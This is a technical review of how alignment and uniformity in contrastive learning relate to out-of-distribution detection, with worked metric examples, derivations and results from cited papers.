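# Alignment and uniformity on the hypersphere, and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

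## Features on a sphere and the scores that flag unfamiliar inputs

Contrastive learning trains a neural network to give similar outputs to pairs of inputs that should count as alike, and dissimilar outputs to unrelated inputs. Each output is usually a point on a sphere. Alignment is how close the matched pairs are to each other, and uniformity is how evenly all the points cover the sphere.

The same points can also be used to detect inputs unlike anything in the training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a classifier for certain skin lesions that receives, in clinical use, a picture of a different skin condition or of skin with no lesion. The classifier will still return one of its labels, often with high confidence. Many detectors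 flag an input as unfamiliar if its point lies far from the training points. Whether this works depends on how training has arranged the points, and therefore on alignment and uniformity.

### From an input to a point on the sphere

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, into a fixed-length list of numbers called a feature vector. ResNet-18, a small image network that many of the experiments use, produces 512 numbers per image, and the larger ResNet-50 produces 2,048. The individual numbers usually mean little to a person, and the useful information is in which vectors are close together.

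A vector has a direction and a length, and dividing it by its length keeps only the direction. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The set of all vectors of length one is the unit hypersphere: a circle in two dimensions, the surface of a ball in three, and the analogous surface in 512. Cosine similarity measures how far two directions agree. For unit vectors it is the sum of the products of their coordinates, so (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have similarity 0.96. Identical directions give 1, perpendicular ones 0 and opposite ones −1. On the unit hypersphere cosine similarity and ordinary straight-line distance carry the same information, because

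$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\,u^\top v .$$

A detector can therefore use either one and find the same nearest neighbours. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) point this out for their own score in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*

### Contrastive training and the projection head

The best-known method is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* for images without labels. It makes two altered copies of each photograph in a batch of N by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Two copies of the same photograph form a positive pair, and the other 2(N−1) copies in the batch act as negatives for that pair. A batch of 8,192 photographs therefore gives each pair 16,382 negatives. The loss, given in the next section, falls when the cosine similarity of the positive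 pair rises relative to the similarities with the negatives. A constant called the temperature divides every similarity and controls how strongly the nearest negatives dominate.

The choice of alterations affects what the network learns. Chen and colleagues found that crops of one photograph tend to have similar colour distributions, and they suspect that a network can match the crops by colour alone and learn little else. Distorting the colours prevents this, but it also trains the network to ignore differences in colour, which is harmless only if colour never helps to identify an unfamiliar input.

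When labels are available, supervised contrastive learning (SupCon) treats any two members of a class as a positive pair, so the loss pulls the features of each class together.

In both versions, a small extra network called the projection head maps the encoder's feature vector to one with fewer numbers (128 in SimCLR), and the loss applies to that smaller vector after it is scaled to length 1. *Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning* (2023) compares this design with the older autoencoder, where a second network rebuilds the input from the feature vector. In a contrastive network, the head takes the place of that second network but does not rebuild the input. After training, engineers usually discard the head and keep the encoder, also called the backbone.

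Chen and colleagues had measured the benefit of discarding the head, the part of the network closest to the loss. A simple classifier was more than 10 percentage points more accurate on the backbone features than on the head's output. They explained this by proposing that the head removes information about whatever the alterations change. To test this, they included rotation among the alterations, then trained small networks to identify which of four angles had been used. These networks were right 67.6% of the time from backbone features and 25.6% from the head's output, with chance at 25%. In telling clean images from noisy ones, accuracy was 99.5% from backbone features and 59.6% from the head's output, with chance at 50%.

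In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) found that backbone features also worked better than the head's output for detection, on every unfamiliar dataset they tried. They think this is probably because the backbone keeps more information. The loss shapes the sphere at the head's output, but most detectors work on the sphere of length-normalised backbone features, so uniformity measured on one may not hold on the other.

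### The detection task and how researchers grade it

The training set contains only familiar inputs. After training, a detector computes a score for each new input, where higher means more familiar, and accepts the input if the score reaches a threshold. Engineers commonly set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs. They don't use unfamiliar inputs to set it because, in real use, nobody knows in advance what those will look like.

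AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. AUROC is the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so 100% means perfect ranking and 50% means guessing. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better.

Suppose a detector scores 20 familiar inputs and 5 unfamiliar ones. Eighteen familiar inputs score above 0.80, and the other two score 0.70 and 0.40. The unfamiliar ones score 0.75, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. A threshold of 0.70 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar inputs (95%) and one unfamiliar input (0.75), so FPR95 is 1 in 5, or 20%. AUROC is the share of the 20 × 5 = 100 possible pairs in which the familiar input scores higher than the unfamiliar one. This is true of all 90 pairs that include one of the eighteen high scorers, four that include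 the input at 0.70 and two that include the one at 0.40, so AUROC is 96%.

If the familiar input at 0.70 scored 0.45 instead and the other scores stayed the same, the threshold would drop to 0.45 and three unfamiliar inputs would pass. FPR95 would triple to 60%, while AUROC would fall only to 94%. FPR95 depends heavily on the few familiar inputs with the lowest scores, whereas AUROC averages over all pairs of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so the two metrics can rank a pair of detectors differently.

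Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warn that papers disagree on which group counts as "positive". Some treat unfamiliar inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones. This differs from the FPR95 reported when familiar inputs are positive. AUROC is the same under either convention, but it doesn't measure how wide the gap between the groups is. They also warn that a good result on one dataset is weak evidence of a good result on another. They tested ODIN, an older detector based on a classifier's confidence, with a threshold that rejected 5% of familiar images. It missed 4.30% of the images from one unfamiliar dataset, Tiny ImageNet, and 50.92% of those from another, a collection of photographed house numbers.

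### The scores

Most of the detectors in later sections use one of three scores.

The first score uses the distance to the k-th nearest training feature. Sun and colleagues divide every training feature by its length and store it. They do the same for a new input, find the distance $r_k$ to its k-th nearest stored feature, and use $-r_k$ as the score. They chose k on validation data, using 50 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes, and 1,000 for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes with roughly a thousand images each. A random 1% of the ImageNet features, with k cut to 10, worked almost as well as the full set (average FPR95 of 39.18% against 38.47%). To set the threshold, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the k-th-neighbour distance for each of n reference inputs, sorts the distances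 from smallest to largest, and rejects any input whose distance is larger than the one at position n(1−α), where α is the tolerated share of false alarms. With 1,000 reference inputs and α = 0.05, that is the 950th distance.

When feature vectors were not divided by their length, FPR95 on ImageNet was about 61 percentage points worse. Sun and colleagues attribute this to familiar inputs tending to have longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, because two long vectors can be far apart even when their directions are close.

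Kernel density estimation replaces the single neighbour with a sum over all of them. Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification*, use

$$\mathrm{KDE}_\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_{y}\exp\left(-\gamma\|x-y\|^2\right),$$

where x is the new feature and y runs over the training features. A training feature close to x adds almost 1 to the sum and a distant one adds almost nothing; γ sets how fast the contribution dies away. The same exponential of a squared distance returns in the definition of the uniformity loss, so this score and that loss are close relatives. The k-th-neighbour distance and kernel density are both density scores in the plain sense that they rate an input by how crowded its surroundings are.

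The Mahalanobis score fits a simple statistical model instead of storing the data. It goes back to *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). One computes the mean feature $\mu_c$ of each class c and a single covariance matrix Σ, which records how features scatter around their class means in every direction. The score of a feature h is

$$-\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c),$$

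the negative distance to the nearest class mean, in units that count a step as small if the classes commonly vary in that direction. With one class it amounts to a single Gaussian bell around one centre.

The model assumes that each class has a Gaussian shape and that all classes share the same scatter. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) shows that these assumptions can fail badly. On NINCO, a hand-checked set of images from outside ImageNet's classes, the score failed to flag 58.2% of unfamiliar images with one strong network and 31.3% with a less accurate one. In the first network, feature lengths varied far more than a Gaussian would allow, and inputs with short features were scored as familiar regardless of content. Dividing features by their length before fitting the model improved detection consistently across 44 ImageNet models, and *MahaVar* (2026) builds on this normalised version.

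Which score is best remains open. Sun and colleagues found that the k-th neighbour score beat Mahalanobis on the same SupCon-trained networks, with an average FPR95 of 11.07% versus 16.52% on CIFAR-10 and 38.47% versus 63.24% on ImageNet. Müller and Hein found that their normalised Mahalanobis score beat the k-th neighbour on large pretrained networks. Both results can be right because the networks differ, and a claim that some arrangement of features helps detection should name the score.

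### One group or many classes

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) sorts out terms that developed in separate fields. The effects of alignment and uniformity depend on whether training treats the familiar data as one group or as several labelled classes.

In one-class training, the familiar inputs all belong to one group. Sohn and colleagues train on the images of a single CIFAR-10 class, test whether the detector can pick out the other nine, repeat this for every class and average the AUROCs. In another of their tests, the familiar inputs are photographs of faces and the unfamiliar ones are faces with eyeglasses. A network that trains on many kinds of object without labels is in a similar position. Here the negatives in the contrastive loss are also familiar inputs, so the loss pushes apart points that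 should be close together for detection.

In labelled multi-class training, the loss can use the class labels. Ming and colleagues, for example, train on all of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and test on images from other datasets. Training gathers the members of each class into a separate cluster, leaving gaps between clusters where unfamiliar inputs may land. The network must also classify familiar inputs correctly, which one-class training does not require. A finding about uniformity in one setting may not hold in the other, partly because "spread out" means something different when there are ten clusters.

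### Near and far unfamiliar inputs

For a network trained on the classes of CIFAR-10, which include cats and dogs, a photograph of a fox is a near unfamiliar input because only the animal is new. A photograph of a house number is a far one because both the subject and the look of the image are different. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, defines near datasets as those that differ from the familiar data only in meaning, and far datasets as those that also differ in visual domain. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) counts CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far.

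Near inputs are much harder to flag than far ones. With Sun and colleagues' SupCon network, trained on CIFAR-10, the k-th neighbour score let through 2.42% of house numbers (far) and 38.83% of CIFAR-100 images (near) at the same threshold. Mahalanobis was slightly better on house numbers (1.51%) but clearly worse on CIFAR-100 (45.50%), so testing only on far inputs may lead to choosing the wrong score for near ones.

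The distinction between near and far inputs is looser for ImageNet. Its thousand classes cover so much that similarity in meaning no longer separates datasets cleanly, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that the benchmark sorts them by how hard they are to detect. Near inputs are therefore harder on ImageNet by construction. Far inputs are not always easy to detect, however. ODIN missed about half of the house numbers, and Müller and Hein found that plain black or single-colour images often go undetected by the unnormalised Mahalanobis score because they produce short feature vectors.

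## How the contrastive loss divides into alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola (2020) showed in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* that the contrastive loss separates into two parts when there are many negatives. One part depends only on how close positive pairs lie. The other is smallest when the features cover the unit hypersphere evenly.

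### Splitting the loss

Let $f(x)$ be the unit-length feature that the network gives to an input x. Take a positive pair (x, y), M negatives $x_1^-,\dots,x_M^-$ picked at random from the data, and a temperature τ. The contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\frac{e^{f(x)^\top f(y)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)^\top f(y)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{f(x_i^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}}\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all such draws. The fraction is the positive pair's share of a total, and the loss falls as that share approaches 1. Suppose τ is 0.5, the positive pair has cosine similarity 0.9, and two negatives have similarities of 0.5 and 0.1 with x. The three exponentials are 6.05, 2.72 and 1.22, so the share is 61% and the loss is 0.50. Raising the positive pair's similarity to 1 would bring the loss down to 0.43, and moving the nearer negative from 0.5 to 0.1 would bring it down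 to 0.34.

The features need a fixed length for this to work. Otherwise, a network that already places the positive pair closest could push the share towards 1 by making every feature longer, without changing their directions.

The logarithm of a fraction is the logarithm of the top minus the logarithm of the bottom, so the loss equals

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(y)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(e^{f(x)^\top f(y)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{M}e^{f(x_i^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}\right)\right].$$

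The first term contains only the positive pair. The second mixes the positive pair with the negatives, and it grows with M simply because the sum gets longer. Subtracting log M from the loss corrects for this, since it divides everything inside the large bracket by M. Now let M grow without limit. The positive pair's exponential is never more than $e^{1/\tau}$, so after division by M it vanishes. The rest is an average over M random negatives, which approaches the average over the whole data distribution by the law of large numbers. What remains is Wang and Isola's Theorem 1:

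$$\lim_{M\to\infty}\left(\mathcal{L}-\log M\right)=\underbrace{-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[f(x)^\top f(y)\right]}_{\text{alignment term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\left[e^{f(x^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}\right]\right]}_{\text{spread term}}.$$

The alignment term reaches its minimum exactly when both members of every positive pair have the same feature. A network that maps every input to a single point also meets this condition, so something else has to prevent that collapse.

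The uniform distribution minimises the spread term, which is the average of $\log U(u)$ over all features u. Here $U(u)$ is the average of $e^{u^\top v/\tau}$ over all features v, and it measures how crowded the features are around u. Wang and Isola consider the best of all possible distributions on the sphere. At this optimum, shifting a little probability towards any region cannot change the spread term to first order, and they derive from this that U has the same value at every feature. The logarithm can then move outside the average, so the spread term equals the logarithm of the average of $e^{u^\top v/\tau}$ over pairs of features. Because cosine similarity determines distance on the sphere, $e^{u^\top v/\tau}$ equals a constant times $e^{-\|u-v\|^2/2\tau}$. Mathematicians already knew that the uniform distribution is the only one that minimises the average of this function over pairs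 of points.

### How far the theorem reaches

Training uses a finite number of negatives, $M$. Wang and Isola show that the gap between the loss and its limit as $M$ goes to infinity shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$, but the constants in their bound are large. One term is $e^{2/\tau}/M$. At a temperature of 0.1 with 65,536 negatives, a large number in practice, this term is about 7,400, while the loss itself can't exceed about 31, so the bound guarantees nothing at this setting. The real gap may be far smaller, but that has to be measured. Wang and Isola also prove that with a single negative, an encoder that is both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform minimises the loss, if one exists.

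No encoder can be both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform on a real training set. Perfect alignment gives all altered copies of a photograph the same feature, which leaves at most 50,000 distinct points on CIFAR-10, and a finite set of points can't be uniformly distributed over a continuous surface. This obstacle is tiny, because 50,000 points placed at random on the hypersphere in 128 dimensions come within about 0.001 of the ideal on the uniformity scale defined below. The conflict between alignment and uniformity seen in experiments therefore probably has another source, such as the difficulty of training a network to place similar photographs far apart while keeping the copies of each one together.

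### The two losses

The limit in Theorem 1 is awkward to compute, so Wang and Isola defined a simpler measure of each property. The alignment loss is the mean distance between the features of a positive pair, raised to a power α:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{\alpha}\right].$$

With α = 2 it equals 2 minus twice the average cosine similarity of positive pairs, so it carries the same information as the alignment term. The uniformity loss is

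$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}=\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}\right],$$

where x and y are now two independent inputs and t is a positive constant, usually 2. Lower values are better for both. The exponential inside is the Gaussian potential of a pair. At t = 2 it is 1 for identical features, 0.135 at a cosine similarity of 0.5, 0.018 for perpendicular features and 0.0003 for opposite ones. Crowded pairs therefore dominate the average, and spreading them out lowers it. The constant t corresponds to 1/(2τ) in the contrastive loss, so t = 2 matches a temperature of 0.25.

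The average cosine similarity $u^\top v$ between independent pairs is an unreliable measure of spread because it equals the squared length of the mean feature, which is zero whenever the features balance around the centre. The Gaussian potential is strictly positive definite, so only the uniform distribution minimises it. The arrangement of N points that minimises it also approaches the uniform distribution as N grows. The values below, calculated from these definitions for t = 2, show the difference.

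| Arrangement of features in 128 dimensions | Mean cosine similarity | Uniformity loss |
|---|---|---|
| All at one point | 1 | 0 |
| Half at one point, half at the opposite point | 0 | −0.69 |
| Ten equal groups, each at a single point, the ten points equally far apart | 0 | −2.20 |
| Uniform, but using only 16 of the 128 dimensions | 0 | −3.51 |
| Uniform over the whole hypersphere | 0 | −3.94 |

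The bottom value comes from the exact floor that Wang and Isola derived. In m dimensions it is $-2t$ plus the logarithm of the series

$$1+\frac{t^2}{m/2}+\frac{t^4}{2\,(m/2)(m/2+1)}+\dots$$

With t = 2 and m = 128, the series is 1 + 0.0625 + 0.0019 + …, or about 1.064. Its logarithm is about 0.06, so the floor is about −4 + 0.06 = −3.94. As the number of dimensions grows, the floor approaches −4, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so almost every pair has a squared distance close to 2.

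Researchers usually compute the uniformity loss on a batch and leave out the distance between a feature and itself, which can give a value below the theoretical minimum. For example, a batch of 129 features at equal distances from one another in 128 dimensions has a loss of −4.03. Anyone comparing published values should therefore check the batch size, t and m.

The uniformity loss only weakly penalizes dimensional collapse, in which features occupy few of the available dimensions. In the fourth row of the table, features that occupy an eighth of the dimensions score only 0.43 worse than the ideal. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking The Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning* that the loss does not respond properly to collapse, because appending any number of zeros to every feature leaves it unchanged, although the features then fill a smaller share of the space. Duplicating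 each feature's coordinates doesn't worsen the score either.

Their replacement compares the features with a Gaussian distribution whose variance is 1/m in every coordinate, since in high dimensions this is close to the uniform distribution on the sphere. If the features have mean μ and covariance Σ, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{W}_2=\sqrt{\|\mu\|^2+1+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma-\tfrac{2}{\sqrt m}\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{1/2}},$$

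which is zero when the mean is zero and the variance is the same in every direction. Fang and colleagues added it to existing training methods and report better results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It has a gap of its own, though, because it takes account only of the mean and covariance. If the features sat in equal numbers at 256 points, one at each end of the 128 coordinate axes, $\mathcal{W}_2$ would be a perfect zero, while the older uniformity loss would give −3.81 and register at least some of the clumping.

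### The spread term as an estimate of density

The spread term has another reading, and this one connects it with detection. For a dataset of N inputs with features $z_1,\dots,z_N$ the term is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log D(z_i),\qquad D(u)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}e^{u^\top z_j/\tau}.$$

The function D is a kernel density estimate, like the detection score of Sohn and colleagues. Each feature's contribution has the shape of a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of the Gaussian, and a lower temperature makes it narrower. Up to a constant, the spread term is the average logarithm of the estimated density at the features' own positions. The negative of this average estimates entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, so minimising the spread term maximises the estimated entropy. On a sphere, the uniform distribution has the highest entropy, so training with this loss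 flattens the density of the familiar features.

On the unit hypersphere, setting γ in Sohn and colleagues' score to 1/(2τ) makes their sum equal to D up to a constant factor. The spread term therefore lowers the average score the detector would give familiar inputs, at least at the projection head's output. When the density is flat, such a score does little to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

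Many papers before Wang and Isola's explained contrastive learning through information theory. They treated the loss as a bound on the mutual information between two copies of an input, meaning how much one copy reveals about the other. Experiments had undermined this explanation, because training with a tighter bound often gave worse features. Wang and Isola's entropy reading keeps part of it, since features with high entropy preserve much of the information in the data. But alignment is a stricter condition than high mutual information. It requires the two features to be close together, whereas high mutual information requires only that one be predictable from the other.

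### Wang and Isola's experiments

If the two losses capture what makes contrastive features useful, encoders with low values of both should do well on other tasks. Wang and Isola trained 306 encoders on STL-10, a set of small photographs, with different mixtures of the contrastive, alignment and uniformity losses and with different temperatures, batch sizes and feature dimensions. When they trained a simple classifier on each encoder's features, the most accurate classifiers came from encoders with low alignment and uniformity losses. They found the same pattern in 64 encoders tested on estimating depth in indoor scenes, 45 encoders trained on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet and 108 sentence encoders tested on classifying the sentiment of reviews.

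Wang and Isola also trained networks on the alignment and uniformity losses alone, without the contrastive loss. On image classification this worked as well or slightly better. The best such encoder classified 81.15% of STL-10 images correctly, against 80.46% for the best encoder trained only on the contrastive loss. The two scored 74.60% and 72.80% on the ImageNet subset, and 67.69% and 67.5% on the whole of ImageNet, where the difference was not much larger than the 0.1-point spread between repeated runs. On depth estimation, which loss did better depended on the network layer that supplied the features. On text the contrastive loss was clearly better, with 77.51% against 73.76% on film reviews and 83.86% against 80.95% on product reviews, so encoders trained for the same two properties can still differ in quality.

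To test whether alignment and uniformity cause good performance, Wang and Isola took an encoder trained at a poor temperature (2.5) and continued training it on one or both losses. When they optimised only one loss, that loss improved while the other loss and the accuracy got worse. When they optimised both, accuracy rose steadily. They also varied the weights of the two losses, and accuracy followed an inverted U. With too much weight on alignment, the encoder mapped all inputs to one point, but accuracy changed little as long as the ratio between the weights stayed below about 4.

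This is good evidence that both alignment and uniformity matter for classification, depth estimation and sentiment, the tasks tested. None of those tasks includes unfamiliar inputs. A classifier needs features that keep the familiar categories apart, and a uniform spread can provide that, but a detector also needs part of the sphere left free for unfamiliar inputs.

### Temperature and the nearest negatives

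Theorem 1 treats all negatives alike. In the actual training updates some negatives count for far more than others, and the temperature controls how much. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, worked this out from the gradient, which determines how strongly each update pushes on each similarity. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between input i and negative j. Relative to the pull on the positive pair, the push on negative j has the weight

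$$r_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}.$$

The weights add up to 1, so the total push on the negatives always balances the pull on the positive pair. Two negatives with similarities $s_1$ and $s_2$ have weights in the ratio $e^{(s_1-s_2)/\tau}$. A negative at similarity 0.9 therefore receives about 2.2 times as much push as one at 0.5 when the temperature is 0.5, about 55 times as much when it is 0.1, and about 300 times as much when it is 0.07, a common choice.

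At a low temperature, then, nearly all of the repulsion acts on the closest neighbours. This leaves space around each feature, so the features cover the sphere more evenly. As the temperature approaches zero, the loss depends only on the single nearest negative, and a network that Wang and Liu trained on this limiting form learned nothing useful. They also considered the opposite limit. As the temperature grows very large, all negatives get equal weight, and the loss becomes the sum of the negatives' similarities minus the similarity of the positive pair.

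That second limit is the mean cosine similarity, which any balanced distribution minimises, and training with it produces uneven features. With a temperature of 0.3, Wang and Liu's CIFAR-10 network reached a uniformity loss of −3.60. With the plain sum of similarities it reached −1.68, which is less uniform than ten separate points. Its classification accuracy also fell, from 83.27% to 74.83%.

A higher temperature also brought the positive pairs closer together. Wang and Liu's explanation is that the nearest negatives often have much the same content as the altered copies, so pushing those negatives away hard makes it difficult for the network to keep the copies close together.

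### Tolerance and the dilemma

Contrastive training without labels treats every other image as a negative, including images of the same class. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so about one negative in ten shares a class with the image it is compared with. As the network improves, these same-class images are increasingly the nearest negatives, which a low temperature pushes away most strongly.

The contrastive loss alone does not determine which different images end up near each other, so any grouping by content has to come from the network and the choice of augmentations. Wang and Liu give the example of four images on a sphere. If two of them swap places, along with all their augmented copies, the set of similarities stays the same and so does the loss, even though one arrangement may put two dogs side by side and the other may put a dog beside a truck.

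To measure how much grouping survives, Wang and Liu defined tolerance, the mean cosine similarity of features that share a class:

$$T=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(y)\;\middle|\;x\text{ and }y\text{ have the same class}\right].$$

The printed formula for tolerance averages over all pairs and counts pairs from different classes as zero. That average could never exceed 0.1 on CIFAR-10, but the reported values go up to 0.61, so they must have been computed by averaging over same-class pairs only. High tolerance means that features from the same class are close together, but it is not good in itself, because tolerance is also 1 when all features sit at one point.

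The uniformity-tolerance dilemma is the conflict between these two measures. Lowering the temperature makes the features more uniform but pushes members of a class apart, and raising it does the opposite. Wang and Liu trained networks at several temperatures and measured the accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen features. The table uses the sign convention of the uniformity loss, whereas Wang and Liu print the values with the opposite sign.

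| Training loss | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Uniformity loss | Tolerance | ImageNet-100: accuracy | Uniformity loss | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, τ = 0.07 | 79.75% | −3.86 | 0.04 | 71.53% | −3.92 | 0.09 |
| Contrastive, τ = 0.3 | 83.27% | −3.60 | 0.18 | 75.10% | −3.69 | 0.38 |
| Contrastive, τ = 0.7 | 82.69% | −3.17 | 0.33 | 69.03% | −3.32 | 0.43 |
| Contrastive, τ = 1.0 | 82.21% | −2.96 | 0.37 | 63.57% | −3.08 | 0.46 |
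| Plain sum of similarities | 74.83% | −1.68 | 0.61 | 48.09% | −1.74 | 0.53 |

On all four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-100 and house numbers), the most uniform network was not the most accurate. Accuracy peaked at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.3 on each. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered accuracy by one point on CIFAR-10 and by more than eleven points on ImageNet-100, which has ten times as many classes.

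Uniformity and tolerance together don't determine accuracy. Wang and Liu also tested a loss that used only the 4,095 nearest negatives. With this restriction, even the plain sum of similarities reached 84.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the highest in their main comparison, with a uniformity loss of −3.85 and a tolerance of 0.03. The ordinary contrastive loss at a temperature of 0.07 had nearly the same values (−3.86 and 0.04), but its accuracy was five points lower. Wang and Liu present the restricted loss as a way to ease the dilemma, since on CIFAR-100 it let tolerance rise with temperature while uniformity barely changed. On CIFAR-10, though, tolerance stayed near 0.03 at every temperature, so the gain in accuracy there must have come from something that neither number measures.

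Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning*, blame the dilemma on keeping the temperature fixed throughout training. Early on, a network can hardly recognise two copies of one image, and its nearest negatives are mostly unrelated images that should move away. Later the nearest negatives are more likely to be of the same kind. Huang and colleagues therefore tie the temperature to the current alignment A, the mean cosine similarity of the positive pairs in the batch:

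$$\tau_a=\left[1+\alpha\,(A-A_0)\right]\tau_0 .$$

Here $\tau_0$ is a base temperature, $A_0$ is a threshold and α is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the power in the alignment loss. With $\tau_0=0.1$, $A_0=0$ and α = 0.5, a rise in alignment from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the temperature from 0.11 to 0.14. They report improvements on images, sentences and graphs. Like Wang and Liu, they judge the features by performance on later tasks such as classification, so the schedule may not work as well for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

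### Regularisers that enforce uniformity directly

Since 2025 researchers have increasingly dropped the negatives and instead added a separate penalty, or regulariser, that pushes the features towards a target distribution. The loss then has the same two-part form as Theorem 1 by design. One part pulls copies of an image together, and the other compares the batch of features with the target distribution. LeJEPA (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) uses a Gaussian as the target. *SPHERE-JEPA* (Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with the uniform distribution on the unit hypersphere.

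Nicollier and colleagues justify uniformity with a theorem about prediction. Suppose someone will later use the features to predict an unknown quantity, either from the nearest neighbours or with one of two kinds of regression. They prove that, for all three methods, the uniform distribution on the sphere gives the smallest systematic error in the worst case. This is easiest to see with nearest neighbours. If the density of features varies, a point's neighbours lie mostly on its denser side, so their average is biased towards that side. With a uniform density, the neighbours surround the point evenly. The theorem concerns predicting a property of familiar inputs and has no bearing on whether an unfamiliar input will have near neighbours.

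The penalty uses projections to measure how far a batch is from uniform. If points are uniform on the sphere in d dimensions, their coordinates t along any fixed direction follow a bell-like curve proportional to $(1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}$. Conversely, by the Cramér–Wold theorem, the points are uniform if their coordinates match this curve along every direction. At each training step, the method draws 1,024 random directions, projects the batch onto each, and penalises the mismatch with the curve.

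The results are mixed. On ImageNet, a large network trained with the spherical target beat the Gaussian one by 1.8 points with a linear classifier (61.0% against 59.2%) and tied with it on nearest-neighbour classification, the method to which the theory applies most directly. This comparison used a single training run. In a test of retrieving another view of the same texture, the spherical target raised mean average precision, a measure of how highly the correct match ranks, from 0.855 to 0.918. Over four runs each on ImageNet-100 and on photographs of galaxies, the Gaussian target did better with both kinds of classifier, by 1.2 to 2.9 points.

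A month later the same group traced part of the shortfall to the random directions, which add noise to every update. In *Expanding SPHERE-JEPA*, Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) compute the average over all directions exactly. The resulting penalty is the average of a kernel function over all pairs in the batch, shifted and scaled to equal 0 for a uniform distribution and 1 for total collapse. Apart from the scaling, the missing logarithm and a different kernel in place of the Gaussian, it has the same form as Wang and Isola's uniformity loss. The new penalties raised linear accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 71.2% to as much as 72.6%, and on galaxies from 72.1% to as much as 77.2%. *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a penalty of this kind with the heat kernel, which describes how heat spreads over the sphere from one point, to help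 keep spurious attributes out of the features.

In Nicollier and colleagues' second paper, the penalty with the logarithm inside the outer average, as in the spread term of Theorem 1, had the lowest linear accuracy on ImageNet-100, at 67.7%, but did best on the texture test. There it ranked the correct match first 95.3% of the time, against 92.0% for the next best penalty. They think this is because it pushes every image away from every other, which helps when each texture is its own category, whereas the other penalties let members of a class stay together. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because they gave the logarithmic penalty a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.05. If the explanation is right, losses that share the uniform distribution as their ideal can still leave the familiar classes in clusters of quite different tightness.

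## What decides whether an unfamiliar input stands out

Both terms of Theorem 1 are averages over familiar inputs only. Detection also depends on where the encoder maps unfamiliar inputs.

The alignment and uniformity losses depend only on the distribution P of familiar features and on the positive pairs, whereas AUROC also depends on the distribution Q of unfamiliar features. Two encoders could agree on every familiar input, and so have identical losses, while one maps unfamiliar images of house numbers to an empty region of the sphere and the other maps them among the familiar images of cats. Inferring detection performance from alignment and uniformity therefore requires an assumption about Q.

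Researchers usually guess how unfamiliar inputs are distributed, often without stating the guess. When they invent artificial outliers to train or test a detector, they most commonly scatter them uniformly in a box around the data, according to the survey *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (2020). Others use the smallest sphere that encloses the data, to keep the outliers closer, or a distribution exactly complementary to the normal data. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) starts from an explicit distribution of unfamiliar feature values and derives how a detector should transform each value. The best transformation depends on that distribution. For example, if unfamiliar values have heavier tails than familiar ones, it sets small values to zero. Two popular methods, ASH and VRA, seem to rely on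 an unstated assumption of such tails.

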